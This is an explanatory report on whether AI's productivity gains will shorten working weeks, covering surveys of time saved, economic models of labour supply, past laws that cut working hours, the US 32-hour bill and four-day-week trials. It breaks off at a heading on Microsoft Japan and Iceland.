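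The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gives a slightly lower estimate of the time saved. In March 2026, a quarter of those who had used AI at work in the past week said it saved them less than an hour, 31 percent one to two hours, 15 percent three to four hours and 15 percent more than four. Ten percent saved no time and 3 percent lost time. About 30 percent saved at least three hours, compared with 41 percent of users in the November 2024 survey. The Census Bureau uses a broader definition of AI that includes voice recognition, so its users may include more people for whom AI does very little.

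Surveys by companies that sell AI give much higher figures. OpenAI analysed how its business customers use its tools and surveyed 9,000 employees at nearly 100 of these companies. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, people who used AI for about seven kinds of task reported saving more than ten hours a week. They may have saved that much time, but they work for companies that chose to pay for the tools, and they are among the heaviest users there.

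### Longer working days

Saving time on tasks doesn't necessarily shorten the working day. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans in jobs more exposed to AI worked longer. It used the American Time Use Survey, in which people record what they did the previous day in 15-minute blocks. The sample covers about 124,000 people aged 16 to 65 between 2004 and 2023. It leaves out the technology industry in order to study people who use AI rather than those who build it.

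The researchers measured each occupation's exposure to AI by using language models to compare descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. They then ranked occupations by exposure and compared those a quarter of the way up with those three quarters of the way up. After ChatGPT came out, the working week in the more exposed occupations grew by 3.75 hours relative to the less exposed ones. Over the whole 20 years, people in the more exposed occupations worked 2.25 more hours a week, and about half of that difference remained when the researchers looked only at changes within the same occupation. Workers found the time mainly by relaxing, socialising and travelling less.

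The researchers explain the longer days with a standard model of pay, in which a worker gets a fixed sum plus a share, β, of what they produce. Output depends partly on effort, which the study measures as working time, and partly on luck. A larger share therefore motivates the worker more but also makes their pay riskier. In the simplest version of the model, the best share is

β = 1 / (1 + rcσ²)

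where r is how much the worker dislikes risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant, and σ² is how much luck and poor measurement blur the link between effort and output. The worker's effort is then β/c. If rcσ² is 1, the worker gets half of what they produce. If AI lets the employer measure effort more accurately and halves σ², the share rises to two thirds and the worker puts in a third more effort.

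The sudden shift to remote work during the pandemic in 2020 made it possible to test this, because employers bought software to keep track of people working from home. Among jobs that people could do remotely, hours rose more in those more exposed to AI monitoring tools. AI can also make each hour of work more productive, which gives workers a reason to work longer. In line with this, hourly wages were higher in more exposed jobs.

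Whether workers get anything in return depends on competition. The increase in hours was larger where a few employers dominated local hiring, because workers there couldn't easily leave for a better offer. It was also larger where firms competed hard for customers, because customers then get most of the gain through better products and lower prices, which leaves firms little to share with their staff.

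There are reasons to doubt the 3.75-hour estimate. It compares the years before ChatGPT with little more than 2023, when few people used such tools heavily. If half of the workers in exposed jobs had used them and the other half's hours hadn't changed, each user would have had to work 7.5 more hours a week to produce that average. The diary survey reaches only about 6,000 of the study's respondents a year, and each describes a single day, so the data for 2023 are limited. The sample includes unemployed people, classified by their last job, so an occupation's average working time can rise because fewer of its people are out of work. The aftermath of the pandemic could also distort this comparison, as it could the comparisons of industry prices.

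Dominski and Lee found the opposite, according to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*. They linked rising AI exposure to shorter working hours and higher unemployment in the main US labour survey. The Danish study found no effect on hours, but it wouldn't detect a change that affected users and non-users equally. Its official records may also leave out an evening spent answering emails at home, which a diary would include. The three results could therefore differ partly because they measure different things. None of them shows that AI has given workers much time off.

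### More work without being asked

Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They were on site two days a week and conducted about 40 interviews with engineers, designers and others, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*.

Employees using AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, "often without being asked to do so", according to an extract in disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken* (2026). They also did more things at once. Some wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, ran several AI agents at the same time or returned to long-postponed projects because AI could handle them in the background. AI felt like a partner, which encouraged them to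 keep going.

Productivity surged as a result, but people also became mentally fatigued and worked hours they couldn't sustain. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, recognised the pattern from his own work and called the productivity boost exhausting.

This helps explain the Danish survey answers. If AI makes tasks easy to start, people start more of them, and each one needs attention later. An hour that AI saves on writing code may be spent reading code that nobody would otherwise have written. The company may still gain if the extra projects are worth having.

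The study describes a single company in the industry where AI can do the most, and did not compare it with a similar company that didn't use AI. Technology workers were also under pressure for other reasons in 2025, when many firms were laying people off. The study is good evidence of how AI can make work more intense, but it can't show how common this is or how much it lengthens the week.

### Managers report shorter days

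In November 2026, 43 percent of British directors and senior managers said that AI had reduced their daily working time, according to *AI has cut daily working time* (Ingham, 2026). The figure was 40 percent in the United States, 38 percent in Australia and 29 percent in France. The research company Nielsen surveyed 1,701 leaders in seven countries, including 350 in Britain, for monday.com, which sells work-management software and so benefits if businesses believe that technology shortens the day. Ingham does not report how much shorter the day became.

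*Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reported in December that most ordinary workers don't agree that AI has shortened their day. The monday.com survey included only leaders, so it can't measure the gap between leaders and workers. The Danish answers are consistent with this, since only 6 percent of the people who saved time said they had more leisure, but those answers are two years older and come from a different country.

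Managers have an advantage because they usually control their own time. A director who uses AI to write status updates can go home early, while a customer service agent who finishes a call early gets the next one. AI also suits much of managers' work. In the British sample, 60 percent said it had cut the time they spent on administrative work such as emails.

But the same group of managers also described new work. About 44 percent said they spent more time and effort reviewing and guiding their team's output, and 55 percent said that finding and testing worthwhile uses of AI took more effort than it saved. These answers are hard to reconcile with a shorter day unless the savings elsewhere were large or the managers who reported a shorter day were not the ones who reported the extra work.

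Their staff have good reason to fill the time they save with more work. In Britain, 83 percent of the leaders said speed had become more important in evaluating employees, and 87 percent said skill in prompting AI had become a key part of appraisals. An employee who finishes early may therefore be rated higher for asking for more work than for going home.

### Why employers may not notice the saving

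A typical user saves time in small pieces. The 2.2 hours a week that American users save comes to about 26 minutes a day, just over a quarter of the saving a 32-hour week would need. Those 26 minutes may consist of four minutes on an email, ten on a search and twelve on a summary. Eighteen people who each save 2.2 hours free up the equivalent of one full-time job, but the firm can cut a job only if it can give one person's work to the other 17, which is difficult if they all do different things. If it can't, its payroll stays the same, and the time goes into small improvements or extra tasks that may never increase sales. This may partly explain why most executives in the four-country survey saw no effect on sales per employee.

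Checking AI's output uses up some of the time saved, and often the person checking isn't the one who used the AI. Suppose an analyst used to write a report in 60 minutes and now gets a draft from AI in 5. If the manager needs 20 extra minutes to check it, the firm has saved 35 minutes, but the analyst will report saving 55.

*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI, shows that the gain is often partial or missing. It draws on a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans about ten common work tasks. Workers saved time on 37 percent of the tasks where AI helped with part of the work, and on 53 percent of those where AI did most or all of the work. About one in six of the tasks done with AI took longer than before. Workers used two thirds of AI's output unchanged or with minor edits, but 27 percent needed more revision, including 5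 percent that they largely redid.

A task that takes longer isn't always a failure, because some people may be doing it more thoroughly or more often. The survey also found that 20 percent of workers now give AI at least one task that they or their team used to pass to a colleague or contractor. This saves the colleague's or contractor's time, and may even leave the person using AI with a little more to do. A firm that used to pay a contractor would see the saving on its invoices, but a survey of users' own hours would not measure it.

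Nearly half of US workers use AI tools without telling their employer, and about two thirds of those pay for the tools themselves, according to a study cited in SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* mentions a news report that nearly half use tools their employer has banned. These figures don't measure how much saved time workers keep for themselves, since a person may keep quiet about a banned chatbot and still hand in more work.

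Workers who do have spare time have little to gain by reporting it. Their manager may give them more to do or decide that the team needs fewer people, and a raise is unlikely to make up for that. If the 2025 Danish estimate is about right, a worker who saves two hours a week can expect extra pay worth four to eight minutes of work a week.

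## Why does higher productivity sometimes shorten the working week and sometimes not?

Higher productivity lets people work fewer hours without producing less, but the week gets shorter only if workers want it to and employers agree. This happened often enough after 1870 that working hours in rich countries fell by about half. In the United States, though, the standard week has stayed at 40 hours since 1940, while output per hour has kept rising.

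### How workers would split a pay rise

Suppose someone works 40 hours a week at 25 an hour and earns 1,000. If their hourly pay rises by 25 percent to 31.25, they could work 32 hours and still earn 1,000. People with more money usually want more free time, which economists call the income effect. But each hour off now costs them 31.25 in lost pay instead of 25, which is a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. If the two effects are equally strong, the person keeps working 40 hours and takes the whole gain as money.

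A common formula for how satisfied a worker is with a given mix of spending and work shows what decides the balance:

u = c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − ψh^(1+1/θ)/(1+1/θ)

Here c is spending and h is hours of work. σ sets how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, θ how readily hours respond to pay, and ψ how unpleasant work is. A person with hourly pay w keeps working until the pay for one more hour is worth exactly as much to them as the hour is unpleasant, so that wc^(−σ) = ψh^(1/θ). If they spend what they earn, c is wh, and solving for hours gives

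h = constant × w^(−ν), where ν = (σ − 1)/(σ + 1/θ)

If σ is 1, someone who spends twice as much values an extra unit of money half as much. When their pay doubles, an hour of work earns twice as much money, but each extra unit is worth half as much to them, so ν is 0 and their hours don't change. If σ is above 1, the value of an extra unit falls by more than half, so they work fewer hours.

Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, worked out every formula of this general kind that lets the economy grow and hours fall at steady rates. They then estimated ν from long-run averages in rich countries. Productivity has grown by roughly 2 percent a year and hours have fallen by about 0.4 percent a year, a fifth as fast, so ν is about 0.2. In effect, workers have taken about a fifth of the gain as free time and the rest as income.

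The table applies that estimate to a 40-hour week, assuming that hourly pay rises as much as productivity.

| Rise in productivity | Hours workers would choose | Rise in weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4%, what executives in four countries expect from AI over three years | 39.9 | 1.1% |
| 25%, enough for 32 hours at the old pay | 38.3 | 20% |
| 100% | 34.8 | 74% |
| 205% | 32.0 | 144% |

Productivity would have to triple before workers chose a 32-hour week. That would take about 56 years at 2 percent growth a year and about 12 years at 10 percent.

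These figures are rough, especially for a fast rise in productivity, because ν was estimated from slow, steady growth. In one version of the model that Boppart and Krusell solve exactly, hours fall less at first, because the economy needs time to build the machines and buildings that go with the new technology. If a third of income goes to capital, a sudden doubling of productivity would shorten the 40-hour week to about 36.2 hours at first and eventually to 34.8. They also cite a 1966 comparison of 18 countries in which hours responded less to income. On that estimate, doubling income would shorten the week only to about 37 hours.

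The model also assumes that workers receive the gain as pay. If owners keep it, workers' hourly pay and hours don't change. If workers receive it as dividends or a government payment instead, there is an income effect but no substitution effect. With σ at 1.5 and θ at 1, which makes ν 0.2, a 25 percent pay rise cuts the week from 40 hours to 38.3. A payment of 250 a week, which is what the pay rise would add for someone still working 40 hours, cuts it to 34.3. People who own shares in AI companies may therefore cut their hours long before people who use AI at work do.

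### Why Keynes was wrong about the 15-hour week

A full-time US production worker worked 3,096 hours a year in 1870 and 1,878 in 2000, according to *Endogenous Working Hours Overlapping Generations and Balanced Neoclassical Growth* (2023). The economist Alex Tabarrok estimates that people spent about 30 percent of their lives working in 1870, compared with about 10 percent today, as reported in Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026). Longer lives, schooling and retirement account for part of the fall in that share.

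The American working week got shorter in steps, and employers and governments both contributed to each one. People once worked from dawn to dark, more than 70 hours a week, according to research by Robert Whaples described in Wake Forest University's *3 ways AI can smooth our inevitable move to a four-day workweek* (2024). In 1926 Henry Ford cut his car workers' week from six days to five, at eight hours a day. The moving assembly line had greatly raised their output, and Ford argued that people with more free time would buy more, including cars. Campaigners for a five-day week also argued that it would reduce unemployment, according to Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster*.

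The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 made long working weeks more expensive but didn't ban them. Employers had to pay most workers one and a half times their normal rate for hours beyond 44 a week, or beyond 40 from 1940.

In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would work about 15 hours a week within a century. He expected living standards in rich countries to be four to eight times as high by then, and he was roughly right. But if ν is 0.2, a fourfold rise in living standards would shorten a 48-hour week only to about 34 hours, and an eightfold rise to about 29. A 15-hour week would require living standards to rise about a hundredfold. Boppart and Krusell conclude that Keynes was right that hours would fall but wildly wrong about how much.

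Keynes thought people would satisfy their basic needs and then lose interest in earning more. Instead they found new things to spend money on, such as air travel and better medical care. Many jobs have also become less exhausting, which gives people less reason to want shorter hours. AI could have the same effect if it makes work more enjoyable by taking over the dullest tasks.

Keynes's theory doesn't explain why hours nearly stopped falling in the US while they kept falling in most other rich countries. Boppart and Krusell point out that the average American worker's week did get shorter, by about 0.2 percent a year between 1970 and 2015. Hours per adult stayed flat because many more women took paid jobs. Lower taxes from the 1980s also made work pay better. Another possible reason is that the median wage has hardly grown since the late 1970s, so most Americans have had little extra income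 to give up for shorter hours. If the gains from AI also go mostly to owners and the best-paid staff, the typical worker's week may not get shorter, however much productivity rises.

### Ten people for 32 hours or eight for 40

Even workers who want a shorter week need an employer who will offer one. The invented firm with ten employees needs 20 percent fewer hours of work once it uses AI. Suppose 12,000 of the 60,000 it spends on each employee goes on health insurance, training, equipment and other costs that don't depend on hours worked.

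| Yearly cost | 8 people, 40 hours | 10 people, 32 hours, 20% less pay | 10 people, 32 hours, full pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 384,000 | 384,000 | 480,000 |
| Fixed costs per employee | 96,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 480,000 | 504,000 | 600,000 |

Before severance pay and lost know-how are counted, laying off two people is the cheapest choice, even if all ten would accept 20 percent less pay to save their colleagues' jobs, because the firm also saves 24,000 a year in fixed costs for those two. If severance pay and lost know-how cost 40,000 per person, the firm would need more than three years to recover the 80,000 compared with a shorter week at lower pay, but only eight months compared with a shorter week at full pay. The choice therefore depends partly on how hard it is to replace the staff. According to Axios, investors also push firms towards layoffs, and a shorter week is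 harder to introduce in a large company than in a small one.

Few workers can choose their own hours. Teams need to overlap to hold meetings and hand over work, so most firms set one schedule for everyone, and someone who would swap a fifth of their pay for a free Friday may not find a job that offers it. Firms are constrained too, because one that gives its staff the time AI saves while its rivals cut prices loses customers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats the failure to turn productivity into leisure as this kind of coordination problem. A law or an industry-wide agreement can solve it by making every firm shorten hours at the same time.

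An employer with little competition for staff can also keep people working longer than they want. In the US time diaries, hours in jobs more exposed to AI rose most where a few employers dominated local hiring. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank with links to trade unions, argues that governments should strengthen workers' bargaining power instead of trying to manage how each workplace uses AI.

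### Why Europeans work less than Americans

In the early 1970s, French and German adults worked about as many hours as Americans. By 2026, the average worker put in 1,800 hours a year in the United States, 1,690 in Canada, 1,500 in France and 1,330 in Germany, according to *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (Baker, 2026). The German figure is low partly because many Germans work part-time.

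Much of Europeans' extra time off comes as holidays and other paid leave. Americans work an average of 300 hours a year more than the French, which is equal to seven and a half 40-hour weeks. If Americans worked 32 hours a week for as many weeks as now, they would work about 1,440 hours a year, which is between the French and German averages. A four-day week would therefore not be extreme by the standards of other rich countries.

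Economists disagree about the cause of the gap. Edward Prescott (2004) attributed it to taxes rising in Europe relative to the United States. Suppose a government takes 20 percent of everyone's pay and returns all of it in equal payments. If everyone works the same hours as before, the average person's income doesn't change, but an hour off now costs them 20 percent less, so they take more hours off. With the same values as before (σ at 1.5 and θ at 1), the week falls from 40 hours to 36.6. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote (2005) instead attributed most of the gap to regulation. Unions in declining European industries had pushed for shorter hours so that more people could keep their jobs.

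This disagreement matters for AI. If Europeans work less because of taxes, their governments have shortened hours unintentionally. If they work less because of regulation, other countries could pass similar laws. Boppart and Krusell think institutions follow people's preferences in the long run, so a country gets shorter hours once its people are rich enough to want them. But Americans are richer than the French and still work longer, which suggests that institutions matter for decades at least.

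Baker argues that the United States could follow Europe and shorten the working year. If AI raised productivity by a third over ten years, the country could then produce the same output and keep everyone in work. Baker puts the new average at 1,200 hours, but 1,800 hours divided by one and a third is 1,350, slightly more than Germans work now. Even this assumes that people want no extra goods. On Boppart and Krusell's estimate, they would choose about 1,700 hours and 26 percent more income, so reaching 1,350 would require a law that cut hours well below what people would choose.

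### What happened when governments cut hours

Supporters of shorter hours often argue that firms will hire more people to do the same work. Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024), in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, explain that this should happen if every hour costs the same whoever works it. But if each employee also brings fixed costs, or the law keeps weekly pay the same for fewer hours, labour gets more expensive, and firms may sell less and hire fewer people.

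In 1990 Portugal's unions, employers and government agreed to reduce the working week from 44 hours to 40 by 1995 through collective agreements, but most of these agreements didn't include the reduction. In 1996 a new government changed the law, lowering the limit to 42 hours in 1997 and 40 in 1998. Employers couldn't cut monthly salaries and got no subsidy to help them adjust. Asai and colleagues used yearly records of all Portuguese firms with employees to study manufacturing, shops, wholesalers, hotels and restaurants from 1994 to 2000. They compared firms that had at least one worker above the new limit with firms that had none.

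Hours per worker fell by about 2.5 a week, or 6 percent, and hourly pay rose by the same percentage. Employment at the affected firms fell by about 2 percent compared with the others, and sales fell by 4 percent. The firms mostly kept their staff but hired fewer new people. Sales per hour rose by 4.4 percent, which covered most of the rise in hourly pay, and there was no sign that customers paid more. Existing staff gained time at the same pay, and the losses fell mainly on owners, whose sales dropped, and on people who would otherwise have been hired.

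Some of the productivity gain probably came from workers being less tired. Some came from machines, since sales per hour rose most in industries that already used a lot of equipment. A separate study found that the affected workers became more satisfied with their hours and working conditions, so they probably didn't have to work much harder to make up for the shorter week.

Asai and colleagues calculate that sales fell by about 0.44 percent for each 1 percent cut in total hours. At that rate, a cut from 40 hours to 32 would reduce a firm's sales by about 9 percent. AI would have to raise output by only 10 percent to make up for it, instead of the 25 percent needed if sales fell in proportion to hours. That estimate is probably too hopeful, because people are likely to be more productive in their 35th hour of the week than in their 43rd.

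The loss of jobs is also uncertain. An earlier draft by Lopes and Tondini, also called *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, compared workers under different collective agreements. It found a small fall in jobs that could be due to chance, steady or higher sales, and some increase in prices. The later paper makes a cleaner comparison because it leaves out firms that the earlier bargaining had probably affected. But affected firms may have lost some sales to rivals that already worked 40 hours, in which case the country lost less than those firms did. Another study, cited by Asai and colleagues, found that employment grew faster in the local labour markets that the law affected most.

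France's law is more famous but harder to learn from. It lowered the legal week from 39 hours to 35 in 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees, and in 2002 for smaller ones. The government also cut the social security contributions of firms that shortened their hours. Crépon and co-authors (2004) found that employment grew faster at firms that shortened their hours early, but the lower contributions could explain that instead of the shorter hours. Estevão and Sá (2008) compared workers in large and small firms and found more job changes but no rise in total employment. Asai and colleagues believe their study was the first to show how a forced cut in hours affects firms' output, so the French law's effect on output per hour is much less clear than the Portuguese law's.

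| Change | Pay | Jobs | Output | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 44 to 40 hours by law | Monthly pay protected | −2% | Sales −4% | +4.4% |
| Portugal, 44 to 40 hours by collective agreement | Hourly pay rose | No fall | No fall in sales | Rose in line with hourly pay |
| France, 39 to 35 hours by law | Subsidies for employers | Disputed | No clear estimate | No clear estimate |
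| Quebec, 44 to 40 hours by law | Weekly pay could fall | No rise | – | – |

Employment didn't rise in the Canadian province of Quebec, even though employers there could reduce pay along with hours, so an hour of work didn't have to become more expensive. *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022) studied national cuts in working hours in European countries between 1995 and 2007. Asai and colleagues count it among the studies that mostly found no gain in jobs.

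The Portuguese firms that shortened their week by collective agreement did better than those that waited for the law. But they already had higher sales per hour, and firms that can easily shorten the week are most likely to agree to it. Voluntary company trials have the same selection problem.

The best-known collective agreement came from West Germany, where the metalworkers' union IG Metall went on strike for seven weeks in 1984 to demand a 35-hour week. The settlement cut the week from 40 hours to 38.5 in 1985, and later agreements brought it to 35 in 1995. Workers kept their weekly pay but gave up part of the pay rises they might otherwise have had. Jennifer Hunt's 1999 study of these cuts also found no clear gain in jobs.

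Eurofound's *Working time reduction and its impact on productivity* (2026), from the EU agency for living and working conditions, reviewed 75 studies, of which only 45 measured productivity or allowed readers to infer it. Some of these studies cover compressed weeks, which don't reduce hours, so there is even less evidence on real cuts in hours.

### The 32-hour bill in the United States

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano introduced a bill in September 2026 to make 32 hours the standard US week. The bill would phase in the change over four years with no loss of pay or benefits, according to WPXI's *Bill introduced to cut full-time workweek to 32 hours, or pay overtime* (2026). Sataua's *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers* (2026) reports that Sanders and Takano present it as a way to share the productivity gains from AI. Sanders introduced a similar bill in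 2024, and Axios judged in 2025 that such a proposal was unlikely to get far in Congress.

The bill's promise about pay gives employers a strong reason to stop at 32 hours. If they could lower hourly rates, a person who earns 1,000 for 40 hours could keep the same hours and weekly pay. The employer would cut the basic rate from 25 to 22.73 and pay time and a half for the last eight hours. Because weekly pay can't fall, the person must instead earn 1,000 for 32 hours, which raises the basic rate to 31.25 and the cost of a 40-hour week to 1,375.

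But that also raises the cost of an hour of work by 25 percent, about four times the rise in Portugal. If productivity grew by 2 percent a year during the four-year transition and workers gave up all other pay rises, hourly costs would still end up about 15 percent higher relative to productivity. If jobs responded to the 25 percent rise in hourly pay as they did in Portugal, the affected firms would lose about 8 percent of their jobs. The Portuguese study measured a much smaller cut in hours, so the real loss could be much bigger or smaller.

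Supporters of a shorter week say the alternative is layoffs. The economist Juliet Schor argues in *Four Days a Week* that cutting the hours in each job would keep more people in work as AI takes over tasks, according to Axios. The studies of past laws give little support to the claim that shorter hours create jobs, but in Portugal and France nothing had reduced the need for labour when the week got shorter. If AI cuts a firm's need for labour by a fifth, a 32-hour week may prevent layoffs even though it wouldn't have created jobs before.

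The strongest objection to a law that shortens everyone's working week is that AI doesn't save the same amount of time in every job. A hospital ward that needs one nurse on duty at all times has 168 hours a week to fill. That takes 4.2 nurses at 40 hours each and 5.25 at 32, so the ward needs 25 percent more nurses even if AI writes all of their notes. The law would force such employers to pay for time that AI hasn't saved, and hospitals would probably pass much of the cost on to patients, insurers and taxpayers.

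Opponents also argue that the bill could shrink workers' pay, as Curtis (2026) does in *Bernie Sanders Just Proposed Legislation That Would Reduce Your Paycheck*, a commentary on the conservative site Townhall. The bill's guarantee rules out an immediate pay cut, but it can't make employers give rises later. If a firm froze weekly pay and prices rose by 3 percent a year, pay would buy 20 percent less after about seven and a half years, and workers would have borne the full cost of the shorter week. Some would still prefer shorter hours with lower real pay to a 40-hour week, but on Boppart and Krusell's estimate most wouldn't.

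### Spain's smaller cut

Spain's government has tried to lower the legal working week from 40 hours to 37.5 without cutting pay. The labour ministry and the unions agreed on the plan, but Congress rejected a bill in September 2025. El Plural's *El Gobierno se deja una larga lista de medidas laborales pendientes* (2026) attributes the failure of the ministry's labour pacts to deadlock in Congress and disagreements between the two governing parties, the Socialists (PSOE) and the left-wing alliance Sumar. Before the election of 29 November 2026, the Socialists promised to finish the move to 37.5 hours and then negotiate a 35-hour week, according to Qué!'s *La jornada laboral de 37,5 horas llega al programa del PSOE* (2026). Qué!'s *Trabajo admite que la reducción de la jornada laboral queda pendiente* (2026) reports that the ministry still described the reform as pending on 2 December.

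A cut to 37.5 hours at full pay raises the hourly cost of labor by 6.7 percent, close to the 6 percent in Portugal, so the Portuguese results are a much better guide for Spain than for the American bill. Spanish firms would probably recover most of the cost through higher output per hour and hire slightly fewer people. Many Spanish workers already have a working week under 40 hours through collective agreements, which would limit both the gain and the cost.

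The conservative People's Party prefers flexible schedules and hour banks, which let a firm ask for longer weeks when it is busy and give the time back later. This can suit both firms and workers, but it doesn't change the total hours people work.

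## What have four-day-week trials shown?

In the main trials, people who moved to a shorter week at full pay became less burnt out and happier with their jobs, and about nine in ten employers kept the new schedule. The trials are much weaker evidence on productivity, because the employers volunteered and few of them measured their output. AI also played little part in the best-known trials.

### How a trial works

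In the usual model, which organisers call "100-80-100", staff aim to do 100 percent of their previous work in 80 percent of the time for 100 percent of their pay, according to *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, the published plan for a British study.

Employers prepare for a four-day week by looking for work they can drop. In the UK's 2022 pilot, preparation took two months and included workshops, coaching and advice from companies that had already shortened their week. The trial then lasted six months, and staff answered the same survey questions before and after it.

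Schedules varied a lot. *The Results Are In* (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023) describes a video game studio that closed on Fridays, a marketing agency whose staff covered for each other in pairs, and a restaurant whose staff worked longer hours in summer but averaged 32 a week over the year. Some employers could suspend the day off if a team missed its targets. The organisers required only full pay and a "meaningful" cut in hours.

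This flexibility is one reason average hours in the UK pilot fell from 38 to 34 rather than to 32. Some people also still did some work on their day off. To keep output the same, these firms needed about 12 percent more output per hour, roughly half the 25 percent needed for a full move from 40 hours to 32.

### What changed for staff

The largest study of these trials, by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and others, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. Schor argues for shorter hours as a way to prevent layoffs. *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the study covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries, including the United States, the UK and Australia. After six months, they were working about five hours a week less. Burnout had fallen, and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health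 had improved, with physical health changing least. Most of the improvement was associated with better sleep, less fatigue and a stronger feeling of being able to do the job well.

The researchers also surveyed staff at 12 companies that had shown interest in a trial but not joined one. Hours and well-being there didn't improve. The researchers added this comparison after the journal rejected the study in March 2024, when referees objected that the improvements at the trial companies might have happened anyway. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File*, employees at the 12 companies didn't know their survey was related to a four-day week.

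The comparison group is much better than none, but it allows only a rough comparison. It makes up about a tenth of the participants, and the researchers surveyed it later than most of the trial firms. New Atlas points out that all 12 companies in the group were American and that they leaned towards nonprofits and social services.

The researchers also gave the referees a table that splits the trial firms' employees by how much their own hours fell. It shows how much more their well-being changed than that of staff at the comparison companies:

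| Change in own weekly hours | Burnout (1 to 5) | Job satisfaction (0 to 10) | Mental health (1 to 5) | Physical health (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down 8 or more | −0.72 | +1.39 | +0.63 | +0.35 |
| Down 5 to 7 | −0.65 | +1.28 | +0.48 | +0.26 |
| Down 1 to 4 | −0.55 | +1.09 | +0.43 | +0.26 |
| No fall | −0.45 | +0.85 | +0.32 | +0.18 |

People who cut their hours most gained most. But those whose hours didn't fall at all still reported between half and three fifths of the gains of people who worked a full day less, so a good part of the measured benefit doesn't come from shorter hours alone. Fan's team thinks a company that collectively values rest helps even the staff who don't work less. Those staff also had fewer pointless meetings. Alternatively, people may give happier answers when their company is trying something exciting, or the trial firms may have differed from the comparison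 firms in some other way.

Employees might also have exaggerated to keep their day off. The researchers reply that satisfaction with time rose by 2 points on a scale of 0 to 10, while satisfaction with household finances, relationships and life as a whole rose by only 0.5 to 0.8. Employees who were exaggerating would probably have raised their other ratings by as much.

The benefits also lasted. Pignon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Making It Stick*, followed up the UK pilot a year after it ended:

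| UK pilot, staff survey | Before | End of pilot | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | 38.1 | 33.8 | 33.1 |
| Burnout (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Job satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.19 | 7.88 | 7.62 |
| Mental health (1 to 5) | 2.89 | 3.27 | 3.34 |
| Work intensity (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.53 | 3.39 |

Only job satisfaction fell noticeably, and it stayed above its starting point. People didn't report working faster or to tighter deadlines than before, which is surprising if they were fitting the same work into less time. However, the table covers just under 500 of the pilot's roughly 2,900 workers, and it leaves out anyone who had left or did not complete another survey.

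Evidence from outside the trials also supports a four-day week. Fleming (2026), in *Reduce or compress?*, used a survey that follows a representative sample of people in the UK, so the results don't depend on companies that volunteered for a trial. A four-day week was good for workers, while a compressed week went with lower well-being among women, except where they had a lot of control over their schedules. *When Less is More* (2025), a review of research on four-day weeks, suggests one reason for the lower well-being is that people who work very long days get home late and have less time for their families.

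### Did firms produce as much?

The UK pilot produced two different revenue figures. Among 23 firms, revenue rose by 1.4 percent from the start to the end of the trial. Among another 24, average revenue during the trial was 35 percent higher than in an earlier six-month period, usually the second half of 2021. The 4 Day Week campaign features the 35 percent figure on its website and describes it as the average increase "reported during the programme".

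That label is misleading, because most of the growth could have happened before the programme began. The comparison period was also during the recovery from the pandemic, and British prices rose by about 10 percent over the following year. Larger companies count for more in the average, so one or two fast-growing ones could account for much of the growth.

The 1.4 percent rise in revenue is more useful. Staff numbers fell by 1.3 percent and hours per person by about 11 percent, so revenue per hour rose by around 15 percent. UK consumer prices rose by roughly 4 percent over the same six months. If the firms raised their own prices that fast, their real output per hour rose by about 10 percent, a little short of the 12 percent needed to make up for the shorter hours. They would have recovered most of the lost output, much as Portuguese firms did when the law shortened their week. This calculation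 is rough because the figures come from different groups of firms and leave out ordinary seasonal swings, so the true gain could easily be several points higher or lower.

Better attendance may have made up some of the lost time. Sick and personal days fell from 2.0 to 0.7 per employee per month. The shorter week removed a little over two working days a month per person, so 1.3 fewer days of absence would have offset more than half of that. But people with a free Friday can move a dentist's appointment to it, and one charity in the pilot informally expected them to. Resignations also fell, from 2 to 0.8 a month per 100 employees. Lewis and colleagues caution that neither change was statistically significant.

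Lewis and colleagues asked employers how the trial had affected productivity, and the average score was 7.5 out of 10. They didn't measure productivity directly because a restaurant, a charity and a marketing agency keep very different records. A year later, Pignon and colleagues asked 28 of the organisations an open question about what had changed, and 46 percent mentioned better ways of working and productivity.

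Later trials haven't filled the gap. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* notes that Fan's study didn't analyse company-wide productivity. Another UK pilot began in November 2024 with 17 organisations and over 950 employees. All eight participating charities and other not-for-profits chose to continue, according to Civil Society's *Charities opt to continue four-day working week following six-month pilot* (2025). But The Donut's *Another four-day workweek trial shows promising results* (2025) reports that only four organisations shared revenue data. One of them, a London software company called BrandPipe, said its revenue had risen by about 130 percent. Growth that large in a year or less probably has little to do with a shorter week.

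### Microsoft Japan and Iceland

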